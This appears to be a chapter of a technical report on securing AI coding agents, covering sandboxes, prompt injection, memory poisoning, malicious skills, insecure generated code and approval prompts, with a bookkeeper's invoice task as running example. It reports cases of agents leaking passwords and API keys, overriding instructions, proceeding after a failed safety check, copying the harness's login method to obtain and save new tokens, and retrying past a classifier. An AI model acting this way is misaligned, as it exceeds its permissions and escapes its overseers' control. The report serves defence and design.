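A passive artifact contains only data for another program to display. An active artifact contains instructions that the other program executes.

| Artifact | What runs when it opens | What limits it |
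|---|---|---|
| Text file or image | Nothing | Not applicable |
| PDF | Usually nothing, although the format allows JavaScript | The PDF reader |
| Spreadsheet with formulas | Calculations and, with a few functions, web requests | The spreadsheet program |
| Spreadsheet with macros | A program that can open files and start other programs | The reader's account, once the reader allows macros |
| Web page | JavaScript | The browser |
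| Script or application | Everything in it | The account that starts it |

The script can accidentally put a working formula in the invoice spreadsheet. If a supplier's name on an invoice begins with an equals sign and the script copies it unchanged, openpyxl treats it as a formula by default. That formula could display a link called "payment details" whose address contains figures from neighbouring cells. If the accountant clicks the link, the figures go to the supplier. This can happen even though the sandbox had no network connection and worked as designed, because the accountant opens the spreadsheet on a laptop that is online. To prevent it, the script should store everything from an invoice explicitly as text.

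Macros are easier to exclude, because the `.xlsx` format can't contain them. Excel files with macros normally end in `.xlsm`, and the harness can refuse to export those. Microsoft Office blocks macros by default in files that Windows has marked as coming from the internet. This is weak protection against an agent's files, because browsers and mail programs add the mark when they save a download, and a file an agent creates on the laptop normally doesn't have it.

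### How chat products display generated pages

A web page's JavaScript runs when someone opens it. If Anthropic served generated pages from `claude.ai`, a script in one of them might be able to read the user's conversations and act with the user's login. Chat products use three browser mechanisms to prevent this.

The first is a separate origin. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. Browsers normally stop a script from reading another origin's data. Anthropic loads the pages that Claude Code publishes from addresses under `claudeusercontent.com`.

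The product then displays the page in a sandboxed frame, an area inside another web page where the browser blocks actions such as opening new windows unless the surrounding page allows them. In Willison's *How Anthropic built Artifacts*, Anthropic's developers say that these frames and a separate browser process protect the user's main session.

A content security policy limits which addresses the browser lets a page load material from and send data to. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Artifacts* reports that the policy allowed a page to run any script but to connect only to its own origin. The company tested this with a page that tried to reach an outside server in five ways, including an ordinary request, an image and a WebSocket (a connection that stays open), and the browser blocked all five.

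Anthropic's current documentation describes a somewhat more permissive policy, under which pages can load fonts from Google and JavaScript libraries from five named hosts. Two of the five, unpkg and jsDelivr, distribute packages from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code, where anyone can publish. If the policy names only the hosts, a page can run code from any npm author.

OpenAI uses a similar design for the interfaces that plugins display in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* warns that if a developer allows one of these interfaces to embed another website, the interface's list of permitted addresses doesn't restrict that site, because the site follows its own policy. MCP Apps, a standard for interfaces from outside tools, also uses sandboxed frames. According to Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS*, developers must declare every origin their page contacts.

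A developer can also write the policy into the page. Willison (2026), in *Can JavaScript Escape a CSP Meta Tag Inside an Iframe?*, tested whether a script in a sandboxed frame could then remove or change the policy, and none of the attempts worked in Chromium or Firefox. A policy inside the page also stays with the file, whereas one that the server sent separately no longer applies when a user downloads the page and opens it elsewhere. Plannotator's *Claude Artifacts* therefore recommends opening exported pages in an isolated viewer and reading their source first.

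### What browser isolation doesn't cover

These mechanisms control what a page can do, but not what it contains. Pluto Security gave an agent a software guide containing instructions to copy passwords from a settings file into a hidden part of a page. In 10 of 85 attempts, the agent did so and published the page. Anthropic's server accepted it because the server checks the form of a request but not the contents of the page. The page was private at first, but if the user had shared it, anyone who opened its source could have read the passwords.

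Approval prompts gave little protection. In Cowork, the model writes the description that the user sees before approving a page. In one of these tests, it described a status page for core services but didn't mention the passwords. In a Claude Desktop session where the agent had broader permissions, Pluto Security counted 28 publications without an approval prompt. A program that searches pages for text resembling passwords before publication would catch many such leaks, whatever the model wrote in its description.

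Another risk is that a published page can get live data through connectors, which link Claude to services such as a calendar or a messaging system. Anthropic runs each call with the viewer's account and asks the viewer for permission before the first call. The page never receives the viewer's credentials, and the viewer can't use the page to read the author's calendar. Pluto Security tested this boundary and found no way to bypass it.

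The viewer's own account is still at some risk. According to Anthropic's documentation, pages can have buttons that post messages or change records through the viewer's account. A misleading button could send the viewer's data to a shared channel without violating the content security policy, because `claude.ai` makes the call instead of the page. A page can use only the connectors it declared at publication, so a page that only needs to read a calendar should declare only the calendar connector.

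### How secure the delivered software is

The bookkeeper might next ask for a small website where suppliers can upload invoices. The agent would write and test it in a sandbox, but the finished site would run on a public server, where attackers could exploit any weakness in it. Most people would judge the site by whether uploading works, which may not reveal such a weakness.

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents write insecure code in situations where human programmers did. The researchers found the exact changes that introduced 105 memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write outside its own data, in 41 C and C++ projects. For each flaw, they restored the project to its state just before the change and gave an agent the original task without mentioning security. A solution counted as secure if the known attack failed and a scanner found no new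 warning.

The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct and secure code for 25 of the 105 tasks (23.8%). The researchers selected tasks in which a human had introduced a flaw, so the original programmers would have scored zero, and the result doesn't show that agents write worse code than people.

Newer models have similar results on a broader test. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Six models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1%. These tasks also come from known vulnerabilities, and the researchers preferred difficult ones, so models should produce working and secure code more often for ordinary software.

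In one task, the agent had to write an import function that reads settings from an uploaded archive. Kimi K3 wrote it, compiled the project and expanded its own test from 27 checks to 33 after finding a bug. The function passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used a reading method that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects inside the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the same method. Running, inspecting and repairing the code had improved it, but none of Kimi K3's checks covered attacks.

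Wu and colleagues also added one sentence, asking for secure code, to the tasks. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) made a similar comparison for Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, on 48 other tasks with five sessions each. The table shows the percentage of attempts that worked and the percentage that were also secure.

| Model and tasks | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
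|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 450 tasks | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, 450 tasks | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3, 450 tasks | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 450 tasks | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |
| Sonnet 5.5, 48 tasks | 94.2% | 86.7% | 88.8% | 87.9% |

A reminder takes almost no effort and can nearly double the share of secure solutions, so the bookkeeper should include one. It doesn't help with every kind of weakness. In the larger benchmark, agents often checked the length of an input, which is part of writing careful code. They almost never withheld data from users who shouldn't receive it, because the specification didn't say who should. The bookkeeper would have to state, for example, that one supplier must not see another's invoices.

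The large difference between Sonnet 5.5 and the other models is probably due more to the tasks than to the model. A single percentage from any of these benchmarks is therefore a poor estimate of how secure a particular website will be.

### Whether another attempt helps

Since a model writes a different program each time, it might seem that a user could generate several and keep a secure one. The Sonnet 5.5 results suggest that this rarely works. If each attempt independently had an 86.7% chance of being working and secure, the chance that at least one of five succeeded would be

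1 − 0.133⁵ ≈ 99.996%.

The agent completed only 42 of the 48 tasks (87.5%) in at least one of five sessions. It almost never failed on those 42 tasks, and it failed all five times on the other six.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They had 32 models complete 119 short functions 100 times each, giving 380,800 programs. They measured the gap

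Δ = *P*(works) − *P*(works and is secure),

which is the share of programs that work but fail a security test. Among the newest flagship models it ranges from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Allowing 50 attempts reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it. In nearly every model, for example, most programs that write a user's message to a log leave in line breaks, which let an attacker forge log entries.

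These repeated flaws help attackers. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) shows that an attacker who has studied other applications from the same model can predict an application's hidden weaknesses from its visible features. Changing a prompt can have more effect than repeating it. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that changing a single character can turn secure output into vulnerable output, although such changes are not a reliable way to get secure code.

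Security improved overall in every model family that Santos de Moura and colleagues studied, but GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than the older GPT-5 mini in most of the 16 categories with the most flaws. The researchers recommend repeating security checks whenever the model changes.

Generated code needs several kinds of check. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared C++ programs from three older open models with human solutions to the same problems. Scanners that read the code found no clear difference. When the researchers ran the programs with extra error detection, 9.3% of the generated ones had errors such as writing past the end of a memory block, compared with 2.6% of the human ones. A tool that searches for errors mathematically had missed 537 of the 657 programs that failed this test.

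### Existing flaws as templates

Agents also copy flaws from a project's existing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) prepared 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. The tasks in each pair were identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other. Each model tried each task five times.

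GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91 of 100 runs when similar code around it was secure, and in 42 when it was insecure. The drop was at least 25 percentage points for all five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In a second experiment, three of the models wrote complete web applications next to others that they didn't need to read. Insecure applications nearby reduced the share of secure results by an average of 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Agents probably copy more when they need the surrounding code to complete the task.

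When asked to review their own insecure code, the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so a separate review after writing is useful, even by the same model. Telling the agent in advance to be careful with existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it. The experiment covered few projects, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the results give a good reason to correct old flaws before asking an agent to extend a project.

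### Packages that may not exist

The upload website will also contain code that neither the agent nor the bookkeeper wrote, because programs use packages, ready-made software that a tool downloads by name from a public collection. A good choice of package can prevent mistakes. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 73% of the working programs a model wrote in Go accepted login tokens without properly checking their signatures, compared with 4% in Python. The Python package won't read a token unless the programmer specifies the signature method, so the model almost always specified it.

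A model can also invent a package name that sounds plausible. Normally the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish a harmful package under one of them, a technique known as slopsquatting. Some packages run code during installation, before the agent's program has started. Checking that the package exists doesn't help, because the attacker has published it. It is safer to let agents install only packages that someone has reviewed.

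A sandbox limits the damage a malicious package can do during development, but the finished website comes with a list of packages, and the public server installs them again. That list should pin each package to an exact version. A version label alone may not be enough, because attackers can move it to their own code, as they did in the attack on the security scanner Trivy. A lockfile records the exact version of every package and can also record a digest of each one's contents, so the installer can reject any package whose contents have changed.

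Pinning also preserves any flaw in the chosen version, so somebody has to update the list from time to time and test the result.

### Recording where a file came from

A signature can show who published the website's code, but not how they produced it. Build provenance is a signed record of the source code, build system and inputs used to produce a file. Under the strictest build level of SLSA, an industry framework for such records, build steps can't access the key that signs the record, so an agent's script running in the build can't forge it. Like a signature, the record can be valid even if the code is vulnerable.

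For the spreadsheet, a simple record would be enough. The harness could save digests of the script, the 400 invoices and the finished file, together with the library versions. If an accountant later questions a figure, the bookkeeper can find the exact script and rerun it on the same invoices.

The new spreadsheet's digest may still differ from the old one's, because openpyxl saves the current time in the file. The bookkeeper should compare the cells, or set the time to a fixed value so the files can match exactly.

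### Skills as saved procedures

The invoice script is itself an artifact, and an agent can reuse it. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) describes how staff noticed that Claude kept writing the same script to apply the company's colours to slides, so they asked Claude to save it as a tool. Claude could then run the saved script in later sessions instead of writing a new one.

An agent loads a skill in stages. At the start of a session, the prompt contains only the skill's name and description (about 50 tokens). If the skill seems relevant, the model reads the main instruction file, `SKILL.md` (around 500 tokens). It opens longer reference files only when it needs them. An agent can therefore have hundreds of skills available without filling its context window.

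Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of such skills, define a skill as

*S* = (*C*, *π*, *T*, *R*).

*C* is the condition for using the skill, *π* the procedure, *T* the condition for stopping, and *R* the interface, which includes the name and inputs. For the bookkeeper, *C* might be a folder of invoices in euros, *π* the checked script, *T* a spreadsheet with one row per invoice, and *R* the name "monthly invoices" with the folder as input.

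A saved script gives repeatable results, but the rest of the skill still depends on the model. The model has to recognise when *C* is true, and if *π* is written instructions instead of code, it may follow them differently each time. The bookkeeper should therefore put the date and number rules in the script and use the written instructions mainly to explain when to run it.

Saving a procedure helps only if the procedure is good. Jiang and colleagues report that on SkillsBench, a benchmark of agent tasks, skills that people had selected and checked raised success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points. Skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points, because some contained wrong or overly specific rules. Claude also wrote the slide script itself, but people saw that it was useful before they asked Claude to keep it. Likewise, the bookkeeper should save an invoice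 script only after checking its output.

Skills can also be malicious. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, attackers placed nearly 1,200 harmful skills in a major marketplace for agents. The skills stole API keys, cryptocurrency wallets and passwords stored in browsers. A skill can do this with a script or with written instructions that the model follows, so a scanner that examines only code will miss some attacks. Staged loading also makes human review harder, because the harmful part may be in a reference file that `SKILL.md` mentions only in passing. Anthropic advises users to read every file in a skill from a less trusted source, including its dependencies and any instructions to contact outside websites.

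### Poisoned memory files

Many harnesses also keep a memory file, which the agent or the user can edit and which the harness adds to the prompt in every session. The bookkeeper's might contain the sentence "This supplier writes dates with the month first." An attacker can misuse this feature in four steps:

1. A hidden instruction in an invoice tells the agent to save a new rule, for example that a certain supplier's bank details have changed.
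2. The agent writes the rule into the memory file.
3. The session ends, and the harness deletes the sandbox but keeps the memory file.
4. Next month, the harness loads the rule along with the bookkeeper's own instructions, and the agent has no sign that it came from an invoice.

The attack now continues even if the bookkeeper deletes the original invoice. Suppose an injection succeeds with probability *p* = 0.1% in each session, and the bookkeeper runs 250 sessions in a year. Without a memory file, the expected number of affected sessions is *np* = 0.25. If every successful attack also writes itself into memory and nobody notices, a session is affected whenever an attack has succeeded in it or any earlier one. The expected number is then

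∑ [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ], for *k* = 1 to 250, ≈ 29.

The memory file makes the expected number more than 100 times larger, although each session has the same chance of a successful injection.

The simplest defence is to make memory and skills read-only in any session that handles outside documents. If the agent tries to save a rule, the harness can put the proposal in a separate file and show the bookkeeper the exact change and the document that prompted it. Keeping old versions of the memory file makes it possible to remove a bad rule later and to find out which sessions used it.

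Shared pages can also carry instructions to an agent. When Claude Code fetches a page that somebody else published, Anthropic first gives the model a summary that describes any instructions on the page without passing them on as commands. Claude Code also saves the full source in a local file, which the model may open if it needs the exact text. Giving someone permission to edit a page also lets them send comments to the agent session that published it, and Claude may reply without asking, depending on the user's settings.

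## Choosing where the agent and its code run

An agent's loop, its tools and the programs it writes can run on different machines. The bookkeeper could keep all of them on the laptop, upload the invoices to a cloud service, or split the work between the two. Any of these arrangements can limit harm through approval, where a person or a model reviews an action before it happens, or through containment, where the environment makes the action impossible.

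### How well approval works

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. The company later put the approval rate at 97%.

Perfectly careful users would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The share of harmful requests that users refuse is more important, and neither figure measures it. Anthropic's data on users' habits is more informative. Experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to check fewer individual steps and watch for signs of trouble instead, which helps only if they notice the trouble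 in time.

According to Anthropic, the classifier that replaces the user's approval in auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which five are overeager. On average, the classifier stops

0.83 × 5 ≈ 4

overeager actions and blocks

0.004 × 995 ≈ 4

harmless ones. About half of its refusals are false alarms, and about one overeager action gets through. For most users this is a good exchange for not having to answer hundreds of prompts.

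However, an agent may try another route after a refusal. Four independent attempts, each with a 17% chance of getting past the classifier, would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once, although a classifier that detects the agent's goal will probably stop the later attempts too. Anthropic recommends auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for it.

### Where containment helps and where it can't

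Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems, once had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert. It had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the picture to a free text-recognition service it found on the public internet. There was no attacker, and Microsoft's engineers consider the agent's reasoning perfectly sensible. Its instructions prohibited the upload, but the network allowed it. The picture was a test image, but the agent could have uploaded a customer's data the same way.

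The bookkeeper's agent could make the same choice and upload 12 scanned invoices that it can't read. In a sandbox without a network connection, the upload fails regardless of why the agent attempted it.

Containment also makes approval easier, because actions that the sandbox already restricts don't need a prompt. Claude Code's process sandbox cut prompts by 84% this way. The remaining prompts are more likely to concern something outside the boundary and to deserve the user's attention. If the boundary is tight enough, the user can turn prompts off. Anthropic supplies a container configuration for running Claude Code unattended.

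A boundary restricts an action consistently only if it covers every way the agent could perform that action. Microsoft found that its agent could still perform an action blocked in one tool by running commands a different way.

Containment can't help when the task requires a dangerous permission. Azure SRE Agent was instructed to shut down virtual machines after completing five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent went ahead with the shutdown based on its memory of a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe. It had the necessary permission, and any boundary that prevented this shutdown would also have prevented the correct ones.

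Microsoft's engineers therefore still want a person to approve irreversible actions with serious consequences. Under the rule they describe, the agent can read freely, must wait for approval before changing anything, and can't delete anything. They admit that the rule treats all changes alike, although restarting a test machine is much less risky than restarting one that other systems depend on. They are building a separate guard that evaluates the operation, its target and the evidence for it, and sends doubtful cases to a person. Microsoft's documentation describes an autonomous mode in which the agent makes changes without approval, so the rule doesn't apply to every customer.

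An agent should ask for approval immediately before it takes an irreversible step. It can change its plan between any two tool calls, so a person who approves only the plan has no control over what the agent does next.

### Where the loop, tools and code run

Sandboxes are now a standard part of coding agents. Rombaut (2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source agents in *Inside the Scaffold* and found that their methods of isolating code were among the features that had converged, while their control loops varied widely. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Agenten-Sandbox* that Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had a built-in sandbox by October 2026. The products still differ in what they put inside it. In all the designs below, the model runs on servers owned by its developer or a cloud company.

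| Design | Loop | Tools | Generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic's servers and connected services | gVisor container, deleted after the session |
| Claude Code | User's computer, outside the sandbox | User's computer | Process sandbox on the user's computer |
| Codex command-line agent | User's computer | User's computer; the sandbox covers only the shell tool | Process sandbox on the user's computer |
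| Cowork, original version | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Same virtual machine | Same virtual machine |
| Cowork, revised local version | User's computer, outside the virtual machine | Local tools run outside the virtual machine | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Cowork, cloud version | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic's servers; the desktop app fetches local files | Virtual machine on Anthropic's servers |
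| Azure SRE Agent | Separate trusted runtime at Microsoft | One microVM per agent | Same microVM |
| Self-hosted Managed Agents | Customer's machines | Customer's machines | Customer's sandbox |

On claude.ai, generated code can't damage the user's computer because none of it runs there. Anthropic has to protect its own servers and keep its customers apart, so most of its preparation was ordinary security work such as network configuration. The tradeoff is that Claude has no lasting workspace and can't open the user's folders.

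Claude Code can work directly on the user's files. Its loop runs outside the sandbox and determines whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive hidden instruction, or a tired user's click, can therefore cause a command to run without the sandbox. *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the Codex command-line agent's built-in process sandbox as using Seatbelt or bubblewrap, the same mechanisms Claude Code uses.

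A user can also add a sandbox from outside the agent. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that run every command from the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a separate Linux sandbox. The sandbox can access only the folders and internet hosts that the user allows. One prototype uses WebAssembly, one Apple's containers and one a virtual machine. All three use the same protocols, so a user can change the isolation method without changing the agent.

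Microsoft originally ran Azure SRE Agent's harness, tools, credentials and generated code on one machine. During an early test, this arrangement failed in four steps:

1. The agent's temporary access token for GitHub expired.
2. The agent read the harness's source code and worked out how it logged in.
3. It started a new login and asked a researcher to complete it.
4. It saved the new tokens to disk for later use.

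The harness was supposed to control the agent's access, but the agent could read and copy the harness's login procedure. The researcher's involvement didn't prevent this.

Microsoft then moved the generated code and the tools into a microVM with its own file system, connected to the loop through a narrow interface. Each tool call starts a new process that ends with the call. Tools receive placeholders instead of real credentials, and a proxy outside the microVM exchanges each placeholder for a credential that works once, for one operation at one destination. This is stricter than a broker that adds the same key to every request.

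### Why Cowork moved its loop, then its virtual machine

Anthropic expected Cowork's users to know less about commands than programmers do. A bookkeeper might not know that a command that begins with `find` and ends with `rm` deletes every file that matches a pattern. The company therefore chose a fixed boundary instead of prompts asking users to approve commands, and ran the whole agent, including its loop, inside a virtual machine. No process outside the virtual machine was authorized to make exceptions to the boundary.

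This design was secure but fragile. If the virtual machine failed to start, so did the loop, and Cowork couldn't explain what had gone wrong. Anthropic moved the loop out of the virtual machine and onto the user's computer, and left the generated code inside. Claude can now respond and help find the fault when the virtual machine crashes.

Anthropic says that moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine and onto the user's computer had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the generated code can reach. This is true of the generated code, but an attacker who exploited a flaw in the loop itself would now be on the user's computer. Microsoft's experience suggests that the move also had a security benefit, since code in the virtual machine can no longer read or change the loop.

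Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, the programs that provide outside tools, out of the virtual machine. They were harder to audit there and broke when the virtual machine updated, and some needed to communicate with other programs on the computer, such as databases. This change probably weakened containment more than moving the loop did, because a local tool that can open any file gives the agent a way around the virtual machine. Safety therefore depends on which servers the user or the company's administrator installs.

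In October 2026, Anthropic moved the virtual machine from the user's computer to the cloud. Felix Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic, explains that users disliked how much disk space and battery power the local virtual machine used and how much it slowed things down, and that work stopped when they closed the laptop (quoted in Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*). Each session now gets its own virtual machine in the cloud. When that machine needs a file from the user's computer, the desktop app fetches it.

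Legouge (2026) reports in *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC* that on 6 October, Pro and Max subscribers lost the option to run new tasks only on their own computers. According to Anthropic's help pages, users on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans can't choose where a new task runs, and Cowork saves their files to their Claude accounts. Tasks already running locally could finish there.

When the generated code runs remotely, it can't use a flaw in a local virtual machine to take over the bookkeeper's laptop. But the invoices leave the laptop as files, whereas the local version sent only the text the model read. A bookkeeper whose clients forbid sending the files would need an agent that runs code locally, and even then the provider would receive the text of any invoice the model reads.

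Other vendors let users choose the location. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes microVM sandboxes that run on either a laptop or Docker's servers, with the same commands in both places.

Companies can also host more of the system themselves. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) describes three ways to host its service for long-running agents. Anthropic can host everything, the customer can host only the sandbox, or, in a test version announced on 12 November, the customer can host the whole service. In the third option, the customer keeps the loop, sandboxes, credentials and session history on its own machines. It still has to send requests to a model, either at Anthropic or through a cloud provider, so some data leaves the customer's systems.

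### What company monitoring can't record

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to record activity such as programs starting and files opening, so that security staff can spot an attack. When companies evaluated the local version of Cowork, they found that this software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine and registered a single process, whatever Claude was doing.

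A process sandbox hides less from monitoring software. The script still makes its system calls to the computer's own kernel, where the software can record that Python opened 400 PDFs or tried to open the tax return. In a virtual machine, the guest kernel handles those requests, so monitoring software on the host may not see them. A company may therefore have to choose between the stronger isolation of a virtual machine and the more detailed monitoring that a process sandbox allows.

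Anthropic addressed this by letting administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges isn't the same as live monitoring. A log may also fail to reveal an attack. If hidden text in a tool's reply leads the agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore recommends inspecting tool results before the model receives them, which a small, fast model can do.

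Isolation and monitoring are easier to combine if the designers plan for both. Azure SRE Agent sends records from its sandbox, including the address, duration and result of every outgoing call, to a logging service that the customer sets up. But these records come from the agent's own platform, so they are less independent than records from separate monitoring software.

### Comparative tests of sandboxes

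Few tests compare complete products. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* describes one from September 2026, in which agents running Claude models tried six types of attack on four sandboxes. TNG turned off the agents' permission prompts so that only the sandboxes could stop them. None of the four blocked every attack. TNG built two of the sandboxes itself, OMAC and a Docker container.

| Sandbox | What it blocked | What got through |
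|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox, on a Mac | Writing outside the project folder | Reading files and using the network; the agent sent a file of API keys to an outside server |
| nono | Access outside the permitted folders | On Linux, reading one secret file inside a permitted folder; network limits needed careful configuration |
| OMAC (TNG) | Reading the keys, and reading or writing outside the folder; a proxy controlled the network | TNG names no specific failure |
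| Docker container (TNG) | Reading the keys, access to the host's files, and unapproved network use | Dangerous commands; the agent deleted the container's own files |

The result for Claude Code seems to contradict Anthropic's statement that its sandbox refuses network access by default. One possible explanation is that Claude Code normally prompts the user about a new destination, but allowed the connection because prompts were turned off. If so, disabling prompts also removes part of the sandbox's protection, and users should set a fixed list of allowed destinations first.

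OMAC asks a person about each new file, host or command, so its good result depends partly on how the testers answered. In the container, the agent deleted only files inside a disposable environment and left the host machine unharmed, so that failure is less serious than it sounds.

TNG doesn't report how often it repeated each attack, and it had an interest in the outcome, so its test is weak evidence for ranking the four sandboxes. The test is stronger evidence that default settings can leave large gaps. TNG concludes that any of the four is better than no sandbox.

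In November 2026, the security company Kudelski published *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), which compares nono with Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. Only nono was also in TNG's test, so the two comparisons can't be combined into one ranking.

### Four questions for choosing a design

The choice becomes clearer if we write down what determines the expected harm. Let *R* be the set of harmful effects that the agent could cause with its access. For each effect *i*, let *pᵢ* be the expected number of times the agent attempts it, *mᵢ* the share of attempts that reviewers miss, and *dᵢ* the damage each time. The expected harm is then

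∑ *pᵢmᵢdᵢ*, for all *i* in *R*.

Better models reduce *pᵢ*, better reviewers reduce *mᵢ*, and containment removes effects from *R*. Four questions help to estimate these quantities and choose the controls:

1. **Can the user judge the action?** If so, approval can reduce *mᵢ*. If not, the user needs a boundary that works without any decisions.
2. **Who shares the machine?** The more people an escape could harm, the stronger the isolation should be.
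3. **Can the effect be undone?** If a backup can restore the damage, the agent can usually proceed alone. If nothing can, a person should approve the action, or the environment should prevent it.
4. **What must the code reach?** Everything else should be outside *R*.

The fourth question includes credentials. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) points out that an agent with too many permissions still has every key it received, even inside a container or microVM.

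The answers to the first question depend on what the user has to judge. The bookkeeper can't assess a Python script but can compare a spreadsheet with a few invoices. In *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*, Anthropic similarly promises users a review of the finished work before it goes out. Such a review can catch a wrong total, but it comes too late to stop a script from deleting or uploading files.

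The invoice task gets different answers in three settings:

| Question | Bookkeeper's laptop | Shared cloud service | Company payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user judge the action? | The spreadsheet, but not the script | The spreadsheet, but not the script | A payment, if its details are visible |
| Who shares the machine? | The bookkeeper's private files | Other customers | Staff with different permissions |
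| Can the effect be undone? | Yes, if the originals are protected | Not if data reaches another customer | Often not |
| What must the code reach? | One folder to read, one to write | Uploaded copies of the invoices | Invoices, supplier records and draft payments |

### The invoice task on a laptop

A process sandbox is probably enough on the laptop, because no other customers are at risk and the script needs very little access. Claude Code's sandbox generally lets commands read files outside the project, so the bookkeeper has to check the settings and should limit reading to the invoice folder and block all network access from the script. Checking the finished spreadsheet once is a better use of time than approving each command, which would add little.

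A local virtual machine is the safer choice if the bookkeeper can't configure these limits or often works with documents from strangers. It uses more battery and disk space, and any employer monitoring software on the laptop will record less.

### The invoice task in a shared cloud service

Suppose thousands of bookkeepers upload invoices to the same service. A leak of other customers' data can't be undone, so each session should have its own disposable gVisor sandbox or microVM, with the agent loop and credentials outside it. The service shouldn't rely on bookkeepers to approve commands, because one person's mistaken approval could harm other customers.

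Sharing an agent within one firm also creates risks. If a trainee and a partner use the same agent with the same memory, the trainee could save a rule that later affects the partner's work. The trainee could also ask the agent to open files that only the partner may read. Microsoft addresses this by setting up the environment for the person's role before the model starts. The role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available, and the model cannot add to them.

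### The invoice task in a payment system

When an agent pays a company's invoices automatically, a hidden instruction or a misread account number could send money to the wrong person. Isolation can't prevent this by itself, because correct and misdirected payments use the same connection and permission. The agent should be able to draft payments but not release them.

An employee can judge a payment if the request shows the supplier, the amount, the bank account and any recent change to that account. The payment system should show these details from its own records instead of a description the model wrote.

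Asking for 400 separate approvals would cause the same fatigue as Claude Code's prompts. A fixed program can reduce the number of approvals by checking each draft against the supplier records. If 385 drafts go to known suppliers, match an order and use a bank account that hasn't changed, the employee can approve those as one batch after checking the total, and examine the other 15 individually. If the supplier records are unavailable, the program should hold every payment, since Azure SRE Agent's mistaken shutdown happened because the agent continued after a check had failed.

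A company may also want to host the agent's loop, credentials and session history itself, to monitor them and limit access. It then has to operate and update a server, a database and the machines that run the code. Anthropic had trouble with the proxy it wrote itself, so a company that hosts its own agent should use established sandboxes and proxies wherever it can, and concentrate its testing on the parts it has to write.
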